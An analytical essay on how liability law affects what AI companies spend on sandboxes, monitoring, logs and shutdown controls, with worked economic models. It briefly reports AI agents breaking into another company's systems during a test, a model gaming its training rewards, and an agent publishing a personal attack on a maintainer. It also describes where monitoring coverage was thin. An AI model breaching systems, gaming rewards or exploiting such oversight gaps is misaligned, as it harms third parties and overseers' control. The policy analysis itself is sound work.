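# How Liability Rules Affect What Companies Spend on Controlling AI

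## Controls on AI systems and the law that punishes their failure

Control infrastructure is the technical and organisational means a company uses to limit, monitor and stop an AI system. It has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and using other software. An agent with the wrong access can harm people who never dealt with the company that runs it, and the law then determines who pays, how much, and whether anyone should be punished. Because companies can foresee this, the rules on liability (legal responsibility for harm) affect how much they spend on control before anything goes wrong, though it isn't obvious which rules raise or lower that spending.

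A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts it into use. The same company often does both. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, run their own models in-house for research and testing. During one such test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

### What the controls consist of

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI system can work without reaching anything outside it. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the system may use. In monitoring, people or other software watch what the system does and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Logs record the system's activity, and shutdown procedures specify who may halt it and how quickly. Much of this is organisational, since an alarm at night is of little use unless someone on call has the authority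 to stop the work.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) groups the company's safeguards into three categories: monitoring, security measures that restrict what a model can reach, and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its makers intend. Alignment changes the model itself. Monitoring and security measures are control infrastructure, which should still work when the model misbehaves.

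For questions of liability, it helps to divide controls by their effect on evidence. A locked medicine cabinet in a pharmacy is a preventive control because it makes theft less likely, without changing the chance that anyone will trace a theft to the person at fault. A camera above the counter is a monitoring control because it finds and records misconduct. The recording may help the owner catch a thief, but it may also show in a later lawsuit that the owner's staff left the cabinet open for weeks. A monitoring control therefore raises the chance that a court holds the company itself liable.

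Sandboxes and permissions mostly prevent harm, like the cabinet, while logs mostly record what happens, like the camera. Many tools do both. For example, the monitoring system that OpenAI described leaves a record and also prevents some harm. When it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

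Companies usually choose how much of their work a control covers rather than whether to have it at all. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tool access unmonitored. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. A change in the law would probably first change how much controls cover, which outsiders can't easily see.

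### What controls cost a company

Neither company put a dollar figure on its controls in these statements, but both gave enough detail to show where the cost falls.

The clearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors, though OpenAI said this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a company that monitored a quarter of its inference would see its total inference bill rise by about 5%. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, and that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

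Staff time is harder to price. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. The products those engineers would otherwise have built account for more of the cost than their salaries do.

Companies have also delayed training and releases. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the release of Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own incidents. Earlier in the year it had frozen all changes to its training environments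 for about a month, and in February it had discarded three days of training after the model learned to game its rewards. Those two earlier setbacks relate more to alignment than to control, but both kinds of work share the same budget and schedule.

Controls also make the product less useful. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that its extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It also restricted the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first, so defenders who wanted to use them to find holes in their own systems had to wait.

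All of this is a greater burden on a developer when its rivals carry on. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Anthropic said it loosened an earlier safety pledge in 2026 because of a "collective action problem": if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place, the others move ahead. In August, OpenAI was the one that slowed down, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to.

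These figures come from the companies, which had just disclosed embarrassing incidents and had good reason to look diligent. They also combine one-time costs of catching up, such as a two-week pause, with recurring costs, such as a 20% overhead that lasts as long as the monitoring does. Liability is also only one motive among several. Anthropic began its security drive months before it disclosed any breach, without a court or regulator ordering it to.

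### Fault, and liability without fault

Most liability for accidents rests on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Following industry custom does not always meet that standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues infer from this emphasis on reasonable practice that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, may already have legal effect, because a court could use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

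Recklessness is worse than negligence: the company knows of a serious risk and ignores it. A deployer that never checked whether its agent could reach the open internet is negligent. One whose engineers reported that the agent could, and whose managers ran it anyway, is reckless. Malice means intending the harm. (Some American statutes stretch the word to cover a conscious disregard for other people's safety, which blurs it into recklessness. The narrower sense is the useful one for comparing deployers.)

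Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals. The victim must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Whether strict liability should apply to AI is unsettled. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed the choice between strict and fault-based liability among the open questions, which it expected courts, agencies and legislatures to settle over time.

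Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised. The doctrine normally requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI system is not a legal person that can commit one, so an AI agent could be treated as the employee only by analogy or through new legislation. Laws that require intent raise a related difficulty. Senator Dick Durbin, in a comment that NTIA cited, urged lawmakers to make sure that companies can't escape such laws merely by having an automated system carry out the act.

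### What an offender pays

Compensatory damages repay the victim for the loss. Punitive damages are added to punish the offender and deter others, and American courts generally reserve them for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. Both go to the victim, who has to bring the lawsuit, whereas a civil fine goes to the state. A regulator can usually obtain a civil fine on a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and sometimes without showing any fault. Criminal liability requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind. Individuals who are convicted may go to prison, while convicted companies mostly face financial penalties, supervision and lost business.

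Any of these can form part of a uniform penalty, which stays the same whatever the offender's state of mind and precautions. A graded penalty rises with fault or falls with precautions. Real legal systems mix the two. For example, strict liability for compensation is uniform, but adding punitive damages for malice makes the total penalty graded. Lawmakers could deliberately combine the two in a composite regime, which sets a high penalty for all offenders and reduces it, but never to zero, for those who monitored, reported and cooperated.

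Grading penalties makes no difference to a company once they exceed its assets, because it can't pay the excess. Such a company is called judgment-proof. Small deployers reach that point quickly, and large ones might reach it after a bad enough accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

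### Three ways to protect a careful company

A safe harbour is a rule that removes or reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions. Lawmakers can write one in several legal forms, and the form determines who has to prove what.

Immunity blocks a legal claim. For example, a judge is immune from lawsuits over her rulings, so a court dismisses them without considering whether she ruled carelessly. An AI company with immunity for a given harm would pay nothing for it and would normally avoid most of the cost of a trial.

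An affirmative defence lets a defendant defeat an otherwise valid claim by proving a further fact, such as self-defence in a civil suit for assault. Because the defendant bears the burden of proof, a deployer that wanted to rely on its monitoring would have to produce the logs.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court draws at the start and abandons if the other side brings enough evidence against it. Courts in some American states presume that a driver who runs into the car ahead was negligent unless the driver shows otherwise. Presumptions can also favour defendants. A statute might require courts to presume that a deployer with certified controls took reasonable care, and the victim would then need evidence that it did not.

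Victims may be unable to get that evidence. NTIA observed that people harmed by AI systems often struggle to prove, or even to notice, that an AI system was involved. It added that better information would also help companies, since they could point to defensible procedures. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. This seems right where taking care reduces liability, but elsewhere documentation helps the company much less and may simply help the victim prove the case.

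People disagree about who should get a safe harbour. Few of the comments NTIA received addressed the subject. Some of those commenters doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause, while a number favoured protecting researchers, and perhaps auditors, who test the systems in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes targeted protection for safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

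### Three deployers

Suppose three companies use the same AI agent to maintain clients' computer systems, and each company's agent breaks into a stranger's network and does $10 million of damage. The careful deployer had isolated the agent, limited its permissions and monitored it, but a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found let it through. The careless deployer had skipped those controls to save money and launch sooner. The malicious deployer deliberately used the agent to take down the stranger's network.

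| Deployer | Compensation where the law requires fault | Compensation under strict liability | Punitive damages | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, controls fail | None | $10 million | No | Unlikely |
| Careless | $10 million | $10 million | Possible if reckless | Possible if reckless, depending on the statute |
| Malicious | $10 million | $10 million | Likely | Likely |

Two existing classifications of AI risk set the malicious deployer apart but don't separate the careful deployer from the careless one. OpenAI distinguishes malicious people who use a model from a model that takes unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved, and Brundage and colleagues separate intentional misuse from unintended behaviour. An agent can exceed its instructions at a careful company or a careless one, so the difference between them lies in the precautions each took, which are recorded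 mostly in the company's own files. The damage may look identical to the victim whether the deployer was malicious, careless or careful.

### The claim under test

If the law punishes a careless deployer as heavily as a malicious one, companies will spend less on control infrastructure than they would under graded penalties, because neither precautions nor honest records will reduce what they pay when an AI system causes harm.

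The claim would gain support if companies bought more controls, looked harder for their own failures or caused less harm after lawmakers began to give their industry credit for precautions or reporting. Evidence that companies avoid inspections and records because they fear how a court will use them would also support it, at least for monitoring controls. The claim would lose support if companies under strict liability invested as much in prevention as companies under graded rules, which is possible, since a company that prevents the harm avoids the whole penalty. It would also lose support if credit led companies to produce thick compliance manuals but did not reduce accidents.

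Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. When reports of failures rise after a change in the law, companies may be causing more failures or just detecting more. Spending figures are also ambiguous, because a company that buys controls after a new statute may be responding to its customers, its insurers or a recent scandal rather than to the statute.

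## How a uniform penalty affects spending on prevention and on monitoring

A uniform penalty does not by itself weaken a company's incentive to spend on controls. The standard argument comes from the economist Steven Shavell's 1980 article comparing strict liability with negligence. A company that can pay for all the harm it causes, and always has to, will choose the level of control that minimises the combined cost of the controls and the payments it expects to make for accidents. Since those payments equal the harm, that level also minimises the total cost to society.

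The company chooses spending *x* to minimise *x* + *q*(*x*)*h*, where *h* is the harm from an incident and *q*(*x*) is the yearly chance of one. It keeps spending until another dollar spent on control would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Careful companies pay the same penalty per incident as careless ones, but they have fewer incidents and so pay less in penalties over time.

Suppose a deployer's agents have a 20% chance each year of causing an incident that does $100,000 of harm. A sandbox costing $3,000 a year would cut the chance to 12%. The deployer expects to pay $20,000 a year without the sandbox and $15,000 with it, including the cost of the sandbox, so it buys the sandbox. It would rightly turn down a further control that cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance from 12% to 9%, because that control would cost more than the $3,000 of expected harm it would prevent each year.

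Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, see a main advantage of strict liability for prevention in the fact that no court has to decide whether a precaution, such as the sandbox, was good enough. A company knows its own operations better than a judge does, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. A fault-based rule encourages only the precautions that a court can identify and assess. They point out that a bonus tied to short-run profit can encourage misconduct, but a court would find it hard to tell a harmful bonus scheme from a legitimate one. Release deadlines at an AI company might be equally hard to judge.

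Fault-based rules also leave some harm uncompensated. Under negligence, a deployer with a good sandbox pays nothing for the 12 of expected harm that remains. If its agents earn 10 a year before the sandbox's cost of 3, it will run them and keep 7, although society loses 5. Under strict liability, the deployer would bear that loss of 5 and drop the project.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result about fines. It models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their products. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* measures how much imperfect training costs the firm, and *β* measures how quickly more data helps. Higher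 fines for accidents raise *b*, and total safety investment then rises less than proportionally with *b*. Where the firms' own spending determines the total, investment is proportional to *b*^(1/(1+*β*)), so if *β* were 1, doubling *b* would raise investment by about 41%.

The fines also reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. The provider may still invest too little, because it bargains with each firm over fees and captures only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy contrasts these results with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak safety regulation backfires, and attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

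The firms in Tsoy's model invest in training data, which is alignment rather than control infrastructure, and the model leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes perfect enforcement of regulation. In practice, some harm is never traced to the company that caused it, so lawmakers need a larger fine. If outsiders trace only 30% of incidents to the deployer, then at a fine of 100 the deployer expects to pay 6 a year without the sandbox and 3.6 with it. The sandbox saves 2.4 in fines but costs 3, so the deployer doesn't buy it. The usual remedy is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of tracing it. A fine of 333, collected 30% of the time, averages 100 per incident. The deployer then expects to pay 20 a year without the sandbox and 15 with it, including the sandbox's price, so it buys the sandbox.

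### When monitoring exposes the company

Like the sandbox, a monitoring system might cost 3 a year and cut the yearly risk from 20% to 12%. But it also keeps records, which raise the chance that someone traces an incident to the deployer from 30% to 90%. With a uniform fine of 100, the deployer expects to pay 6 a year in fines if it doesn't monitor (20% × 30% × 100). If it does, it expects to pay 10.8 in fines (12% × 90% × 100) plus 3 for the system, or 13.8 in all. It therefore won't monitor, although monitoring would reduce expected harm by 8 a year at a cost of 3.

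If lawmakers raise the fine, the problem gets worse. At a fine of 333, the deployer expects to pay 20 without monitoring and 39 with it, so the gap widens from 7.8 to 19. Monitoring triples the chance of tracing an incident. Unless it also cuts the number of incidents by more than two-thirds, a company that monitors will expect to pay more in fines than one that doesn't, whatever the size of the fine.

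Arlen (1994) named the problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls to look for fraud. Without recordings, five brokers commit fraud and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of catching each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With recordings, only three commit fraud, but the chance of catching each rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of recording.

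Monitoring that works much better than this can pay for itself under a uniform fine, but only if the fine is high enough to make the company overspend on prevention. Suppose the deployer's system cut the yearly risk to 4%, which would prevent 16 of harm. For a company whose incidents come to light 90% of the time, a fine of 111 matches the harm, because the company pays an average of 100 per incident. At that fine, monitoring would save the deployer only 2.7 in fines, slightly less than the system costs. The deployer would monitor if the fine were 333, but it would then expect to pay 300 for every incident that did 100 of harm, so it would overspend on sandboxes and give up useful work. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that a fixed fine can't produce the right amount of monitoring along with the right amount of prevention and activity.

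The seriousness of this problem depends on what outsiders could find without the company's records. If they could trace most incidents, monitoring would add little to the company's exposure. In the original example, with a fine of 100, the deployer would choose to monitor once the chance of tracing an incident without its records rose above 69%. An agent that takes down a hospital's network will probably leave plenty of evidence on the hospital's side, but one that quietly copies a customer list may leave little.

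The evidence that companies avoid monitoring is weaker than the theoretical argument that they would. Arlen and Kraakman mention the American firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. The government later obtained evidence against the firm from its documents and its recordings of traders' calls. The case shows that records can hurt the company that keeps them, but it doesn't show that other companies stopped keeping records as a result.

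*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that insurers and policyholders trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that forensic findings then stay undisclosed because they might serve as evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. But if the reason is fear of proving negligence, the problem also arises under a fault-based rule, because a company that suspects it was careless has little to gain from an investigation there either.

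The theory needs some adjustment for AI, because it is mainly about employees who break the law deliberately and might not if they expected to get caught. Arlen and Kraakman worry that employees won't believe a company's threat to monitor them, because once the threat has deterred them, the company can save money by not carrying it out. This matters less for an AI agent, which a company often monitors in order to interrupt it, because that requires actually running the monitor. Their point about what happens after an incident also applies to AI. Investigating or reporting an incident can't undo it, and may bring a fine that the company would otherwise have escaped. Under a uniform penalty, the company's main reason to investigate is to prevent a repeat, and it has even less reason to tell anyone.

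### A high fine with a discount for monitoring

Arlen and Kraakman favour a composite regime as the most widely useful solution. Companies that fail to monitor, investigate or report pay a default fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection without those efforts. Companies that do all three properly pay a residual fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection with those efforts. For the deployer, the default fine is 333 (100 ÷ 0.3) and the residual fine is 111 (100 ÷ 0.9).

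| Fine per traced incident | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring | Does the deployer monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for everyone | 6 | 13.8 | No |
| 333 for everyone | 20 | 39 | No |
| 333, or 111 with monitoring | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| 333, or nothing with monitoring | 20 | 3 | Yes |

With fines of 333 and 111, the deployer's expected costs equal society's: 20 of harm without monitoring, or 12 of harm plus 3 for the system with monitoring. It therefore monitors for the same reason it bought the sandbox.

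Dropping the residual fine would also lead the deployer to monitor, at lower cost to itself, but would leave it no financial reason to prevent the incidents that monitoring misses. It would refuse a sandbox that cost 2 and cut the remaining risk from 12% to 6%, although the sandbox would prevent 6 of harm a year. With the residual fine of 111, it would expect to pay 100 per incident and would buy the sandbox.

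Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for AI audits that is close to a composite regime. It draws on existing schemes that can reduce penalties for organisations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. However, those schemes can also grant immunity, which would remove the residual fine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification because it would replace liability insurance with something cruder.

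The discount must also be large enough to make a company report what it finds, and in the example it is slightly too small. Suppose the deployer discovers an incident and will be fined 111 if it reports it. If it stays silent and outsiders find out, it loses the discount and pays 333. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence costs 100 on average, which is less than the fine for reporting. To change that, lawmakers would have to raise the default fine above about 370, or raise the chance of discovery above one in three, perhaps by paying employees who come forward.

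Under a composite regime, courts have to decide whether a company monitored well enough, and they will sometimes get this wrong. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to assess durable equipment, such as cameras and tape recorders, more easily than human effort. By the same reasoning, a court could probably establish more easily that an AI company kept logs than that anyone competent was reading them. Even so, Arlen and Kraakman argue that a poorly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas a uniform penalty may produce none.

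Arlen and Kraakman also consider two ways to avoid judging the quality of a company's monitoring. Prosecutors could promise not to use a company's own findings against it, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would risk enormous fines by trusting the authorities to ignore what they know. Alternatively, courts could set every fine at the harm divided by the actual chance of detection, which would give the same fines of 333 and 111 in the example. Courts would then have to estimate that chance instead of judging conduct, and a company would still do better by keeping quiet about an incident it had already found. As of 1997, Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that had tried this second approach.

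None of these results depends on how the law treats malice. If a malicious deployer had to pay 1,000 and everyone else 100, the careless deployer would still face an expected cost of 6 without monitoring and 13.8 with it, so it wouldn't monitor. Halving the fine for carelessness wouldn't help either, since the figures would then be 3 and 8.4. Monitoring becomes worthwhile when the fine is lower for companies that monitor, which a surcharge for malice doesn't achieve. So when a penalty that ignores both intent and precautions discourages monitoring, it does so because it ignores precautions.

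### Penalties that a company can suffer only once

A uniform penalty can weaken monitoring even when every offence is discovered, if a single offence is enough to destroy the company. This can happen even when the fine is small, because a convicted company may lose a licence it can't operate without, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in effect did, or lose its government contracts or its customers' trust.

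*Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) models a company with assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will certainly commit an offence unless monitored. Moderate monitoring prevents each offence with a probability of 20%, and extensive monitoring with a probability of 50%. The authorities detect every offence that occurs, so monitoring does not affect whether an offence is exposed.

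If one offence destroys the company, it survives only when neither employee offends. The chance of that is 4% with moderate monitoring (0.2 × 0.2) and 25% with extensive monitoring (0.5 × 0.5), so extensive monitoring cuts the expected loss from 96 to 75, a saving of 21. Hamdani and Klement compare this with a fine of 50 per offence, and with a "pervasiveness" standard under which the company is liable, and collapses, only if both employees offend.

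| Rule | Expected loss, moderate monitoring | Expected loss, extensive monitoring | Saving from better monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offence destroys the company | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 per offence | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Only two offences trigger liability | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If upgrading from moderate to extensive monitoring costs 25, the company will buy the upgrade under either of the milder rules but not under the threat of destruction. Much of the benefit of better monitoring comes from reducing two offences to one, which is worth nothing to the company if a single offence is enough to destroy it.

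The effect grows quickly with the size of the company. With ten employees instead of two, there would be only about one chance in a thousand that nobody offended, even with extensive monitoring. Upgrading to extensive monitoring would reduce the expected penalty by roughly 0.1 under the threat of destruction, compared with 30 under a fine of 10 per offence. Hamdani and Klement expect the threat to fail most often in large, decentralised organisations, where offences are hard to eliminate. A company that runs thousands of AI agents might seem to fit that description.

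Two changes to the example, both plausible for AI, would reverse or remove the result. Better technology could reverse it. If a company with extensive monitoring could move to a system that prevented each offence with a probability of 95%, the upgrade would save it about 65 under the threat of destruction but only 45 under fines of 50, so harsh penalties work well on companies that can get close to zero incidents. The result disappears if the two employees' offences are perfectly correlated. The example treats them as independent, but agents running on the same model may well fail together. If both always offend or neither does, better monitoring saves 30 under all three rules, and the threat of destruction is no worse than the others.

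The pervasiveness standard would also be risky for AI, because the company pays nothing for a first offence and one incident with a capable agent could be very serious. Hamdani and Klement accept that for some offences a single case is enough to show that a company failed to monitor. They generally advise relying on fines that don't put companies out of business. Where that isn't possible, they note that a negligence rule can also preserve the incentive to monitor, since a company that monitored properly would escape the penalty.

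### Companies that cannot pay

The baseline argument assumed the company could pay for the harm, but a judgment-proof company can't. Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his analysis to AI legal services, many of which come from early-stage companies with little money.

The sandbox in the earlier example costs 3 and cuts the yearly chance of 100 in harm from 20% to 12%. Even if outsiders trace every incident, a deployer with assets of 30 can lose no more than 30. It expects to lose 6 a year without the sandbox and 3.6 with it, a saving of 2.4, so the sandbox isn't worth buying. Strict liability doesn't give any deployer with assets below 37.5 enough reason to buy the sandbox, and a higher fine makes no difference.

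Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability in this situation. A deployer that installs the sandbox meets the standard of care and pays only 3, which is less than the 6 it would lose by being careless. Meeting the standard removes its liability altogether, whereas taking care under strict liability only reduces the chance of losing everything. This can be enough to persuade a company with few assets to take care.

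The composite regime works only for richer companies. Take a deployer with assets of 100, facing a fine of 333 without monitoring and 111 with it. It can't pay either fine in full, so it loses 100 in both cases. Its expected costs are 6 without monitoring and 13.8 with it, the same as under a uniform fine of 100, so it doesn't monitor. In this example, the discount leads deployers to monitor only if their assets exceed 250, or two and a half times the harm. A start-up whose agent could do millions of dollars of damage is unlikely to have assets that large relative to the harm.

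The evidence for this problem is better than for the others. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study by Mark Cohen, who found that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes in the United States between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring developers of the most advanced AI systems, reports strong evidence from environmental liability that companies with limited assets behave as the theory predicts, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes.

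Insurance would help by replacing a loss the company can't pay with a premium it can. If the premium reflected the risk, the deployer would pay about 20 a year without the sandbox and 12 with it, so it would buy the sandbox. The law would have to require the policy, because a company has no reason to insure against a liability it will never pay in full. The insurer would also need to see what controls the company had and price them correctly, which is difficult while AI incidents are rare and companies keep their findings to themselves.

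Arlen and Kraakman suggest another approach for companies that may be insolvent after an accident: inspect their monitoring regularly and fine them for shortcomings before any harm occurs. The deployer with assets of 100 is better off by 7.8 a year without monitoring, so an annual inspection with a fine of 8 for having no monitoring system would change its decision. The deployer could pay that fine, but not one of 333.

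## What changes when a court cannot tell a careless deployer from a malicious one

In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write blog posts, and did not read the post before it appeared. The post might have read the same if the operator had ordered the attack. Yao (2026) uses the case in *Acting with AI* to ask who is responsible for a harmful message that no human reviewed.

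Only the deployer's own records, such as the agent's instructions and any warnings that staff ignored, would show whether it was careless or malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risk isn't public. Developers, application builders, deployers and users also share the responsibility.

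A court may also find that nobody ordered the harmful act. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was lawful and too general to show that the user wanted the copying, though someone who did want it could have typed the same request. Where a statute requires intent, as American hacking law does, what the user wanted can decide whether there was a crime. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, but a court must still work out what the company knew and wanted.

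Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts infer human fault from how the system operates. The goals it pursued would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for reasonable care. A sandbox would then be evidence as well as a barrier, since a company that wanted its agent to break into other networks would hardly pay to confine it. (A malicious company that knew this might build a flimsy sandbox for show.)

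### The value of an accurate verdict

Suppose a deployer is careless but not malicious. Its expected penalty each year is

*p* × *q* × [*r* × *L* + (1 − *r*) × *M*]

where *p* is the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the deployer, and *r* is the chance that the court judges the deployer correctly. *L* is the lower penalty, for carelessness, and *M* is the higher one, for malice.

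Let *p* be 10%, *q* be 1, *L* be 100 and *M* be 500. Suppose *r* is 50% without logs, so the deployer expects to pay 10% × (50 + 250), or 30. If logs of what staff told the agent to do raise *r* to 90%, the expected penalty falls to 10% × (90 + 50), or 14. The deployer would therefore pay up to 16 a year for logs. Under a uniform penalty of 300, it would expect to pay 30 with or without logs, so they would be worth nothing to it as evidence.

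In general, logs are worth *p* × *q* × (*M* − *L*) multiplied by the increase in *r*. They are worth nothing if the two penalties are equal, or if the court would reach the same verdict without them.

The earlier finding that a surcharge for malice gives a careless company no reason to monitor assumed that courts always recognise malice. When they don't, a company that meant no harm risks paying the surcharge, and records help it avoid that.

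Raising *M* makes logs more valuable, but it also raises the expected penalty for a careless deployer who has none. If the penalty for malice were 1,000, logs would be worth 36, but a careless deployer without them would expect to pay 55. Block and Sidak make a similar argument about price-fixing in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*. They oppose threatening exorbitant penalties that the authorities would rarely enforce, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake legitimate competition for collusion.

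Juries might also misjudge companies systematically. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, cites research by Hans that found no support for the simple version of the idea that juries blame companies because they can afford to pay.

The distinction between care and carelessness matters more to a careful deployer than the one between carelessness and malice. Suppose the law charges careless and malicious deployers 300 each and charges careful ones nothing. With the same chances as before, a careful deployer expects to pay 15 without logs and 3 with them, so it would pay up to 12 a year to keep them. A law can therefore treat carelessness and malice alike and still make logs valuable to careful companies. But a careless deployer would expect to pay 15 without logs and 27 with them, so it would rather not keep any.

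### The step from carelessness to malice

The older argument for graded penalties is that they give offenders a reason not to commit a worse crime. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), pointed out that if the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the additional deterrence against the worse crime marginal deterrence.

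The analogy is imperfect for AI deployers. In the example, a careless deployer has a 10% chance of causing harm, so it expects to pay 30 under a uniform penalty of 300 per incident. A deployer that tries to cause the harm will probably succeed, so it expects to pay close to 300, almost 270 more than the careless one.

The problem is more serious once an incident has begun. Suppose a careless deployer discovers its agent inside a stranger's network. The deployer already faces the penalty of 300, and leaving the agent there to copy valuable data would not increase it. The penalty therefore gives the deployer no reason to use its shutdown tools, although compensation that rises with the damage would give it some.

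*Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* (Lionel, 2015) models a similar situation, in which offenders can pay for precautions that make a second, aggravated harm less likely. Lionel finds that marginal deterrence is worthwhile even when the basic harm is severe. The same reasoning suggests that a deployer that has already been careless should still gain something by limiting the damage.

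Graded penalties can also fail if courts make too many mistakes. If a court identifies each kind of deployer correctly only half the time, both expect to pay 300 per incident, the same as under the uniform penalty. If it is right 90% of the time, the careless deployer expects to pay 140 and the malicious one 460. Stigler made the related point that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the extra penalty a person risks by offending.

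Worse acts do not always need higher penalties. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), also by Shavell, shows that this depends on how the authorities catch offenders. If general policing makes every act equally likely to be detected, higher penalties for worse acts steer people who will offend anyway towards less harmful ones. If the authorities can target particular acts, the best penalties are equal, and the authorities can discourage worse acts by putting more effort into detecting them.

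The first condition seems to fit AI incidents better. An investigator who can't tell carelessness from malice at the outset can't easily put more effort into the malicious cases. That would change if malicious deployers left a recognisable trace, such as a payment from a victim's competitor.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, also assume that the authorities monitor all levels of an activity equally, but let them prosecute and punish different levels at different rates. They find that for the less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. For the more harmful acts, the penalty may need to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on the relative costs of monitoring and punishment. So an argument for grading penalties doesn't establish how large the gap between *L* and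 *M* should be.

The evidence on marginal deterrence mostly concerns what governments do. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* uses data on American prison inmates' sentences and differences between states over 50 years, and finds that penalties rise with the severity of the offence. This fits the theory, but legislators might grade sentences simply because they think worse crimes deserve more punishment. The finding also provides little evidence of how companies would respond.

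### When companies don't know how much care is enough

So far, the deployer has known whether a court would consider its controls reasonable. A real company has to choose its controls before it knows this, and the uncertainty can make it spend too much as well as too little.

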